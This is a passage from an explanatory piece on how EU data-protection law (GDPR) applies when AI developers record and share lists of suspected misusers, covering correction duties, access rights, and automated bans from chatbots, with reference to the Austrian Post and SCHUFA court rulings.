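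Companies must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and correct errors promptly. Labeling a user a "suspected chemical-weapons developer" could be inaccurate if the company knows only that she asked three questions about nerve agents. Recording the date and describing what happened would be safer. Companies must also delete the entry when they no longer need it.

The student can ask company A what data it holds about her and who received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can generally demand the names of the recipients, not just a description such as "partners". The other developers must normally tell her within a month that they have her data. The law allows exceptions if telling her would seriously undermine the purpose of the processing, and developers would probably use them for suspected attackers, but the exceptions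 could hardly justify keeping the whole list secret forever.

If she shows that the entry is wrong, company A must correct or erase it and tell every recipient, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Telling them would be very hard if nobody had recorded who downloaded the list. If Google had shared the San Francisco father's details in the EU, the rule would have required it to pass on any correction, but not to give him his account back.

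The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly accepted, but the person must usually still be able to challenge the result and have a human review it. The law is unsettled on whether losing access to a chatbot is significant enough. It probably isn't for someone who occasionally asks for recipes, but the case is much stronger for a programmer who loses access to five companies' models and cannot do her job.

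A clearing house could fall under this rule even if it never closed an account itself. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on the score to refuse a loan. By the same reasoning, a clearing house that gave each user a risk score might be making the decision if developers banned almost everyone who scored above a certain number. That would probably still be true if an employee at each company approved every ban without looking at the evidence.
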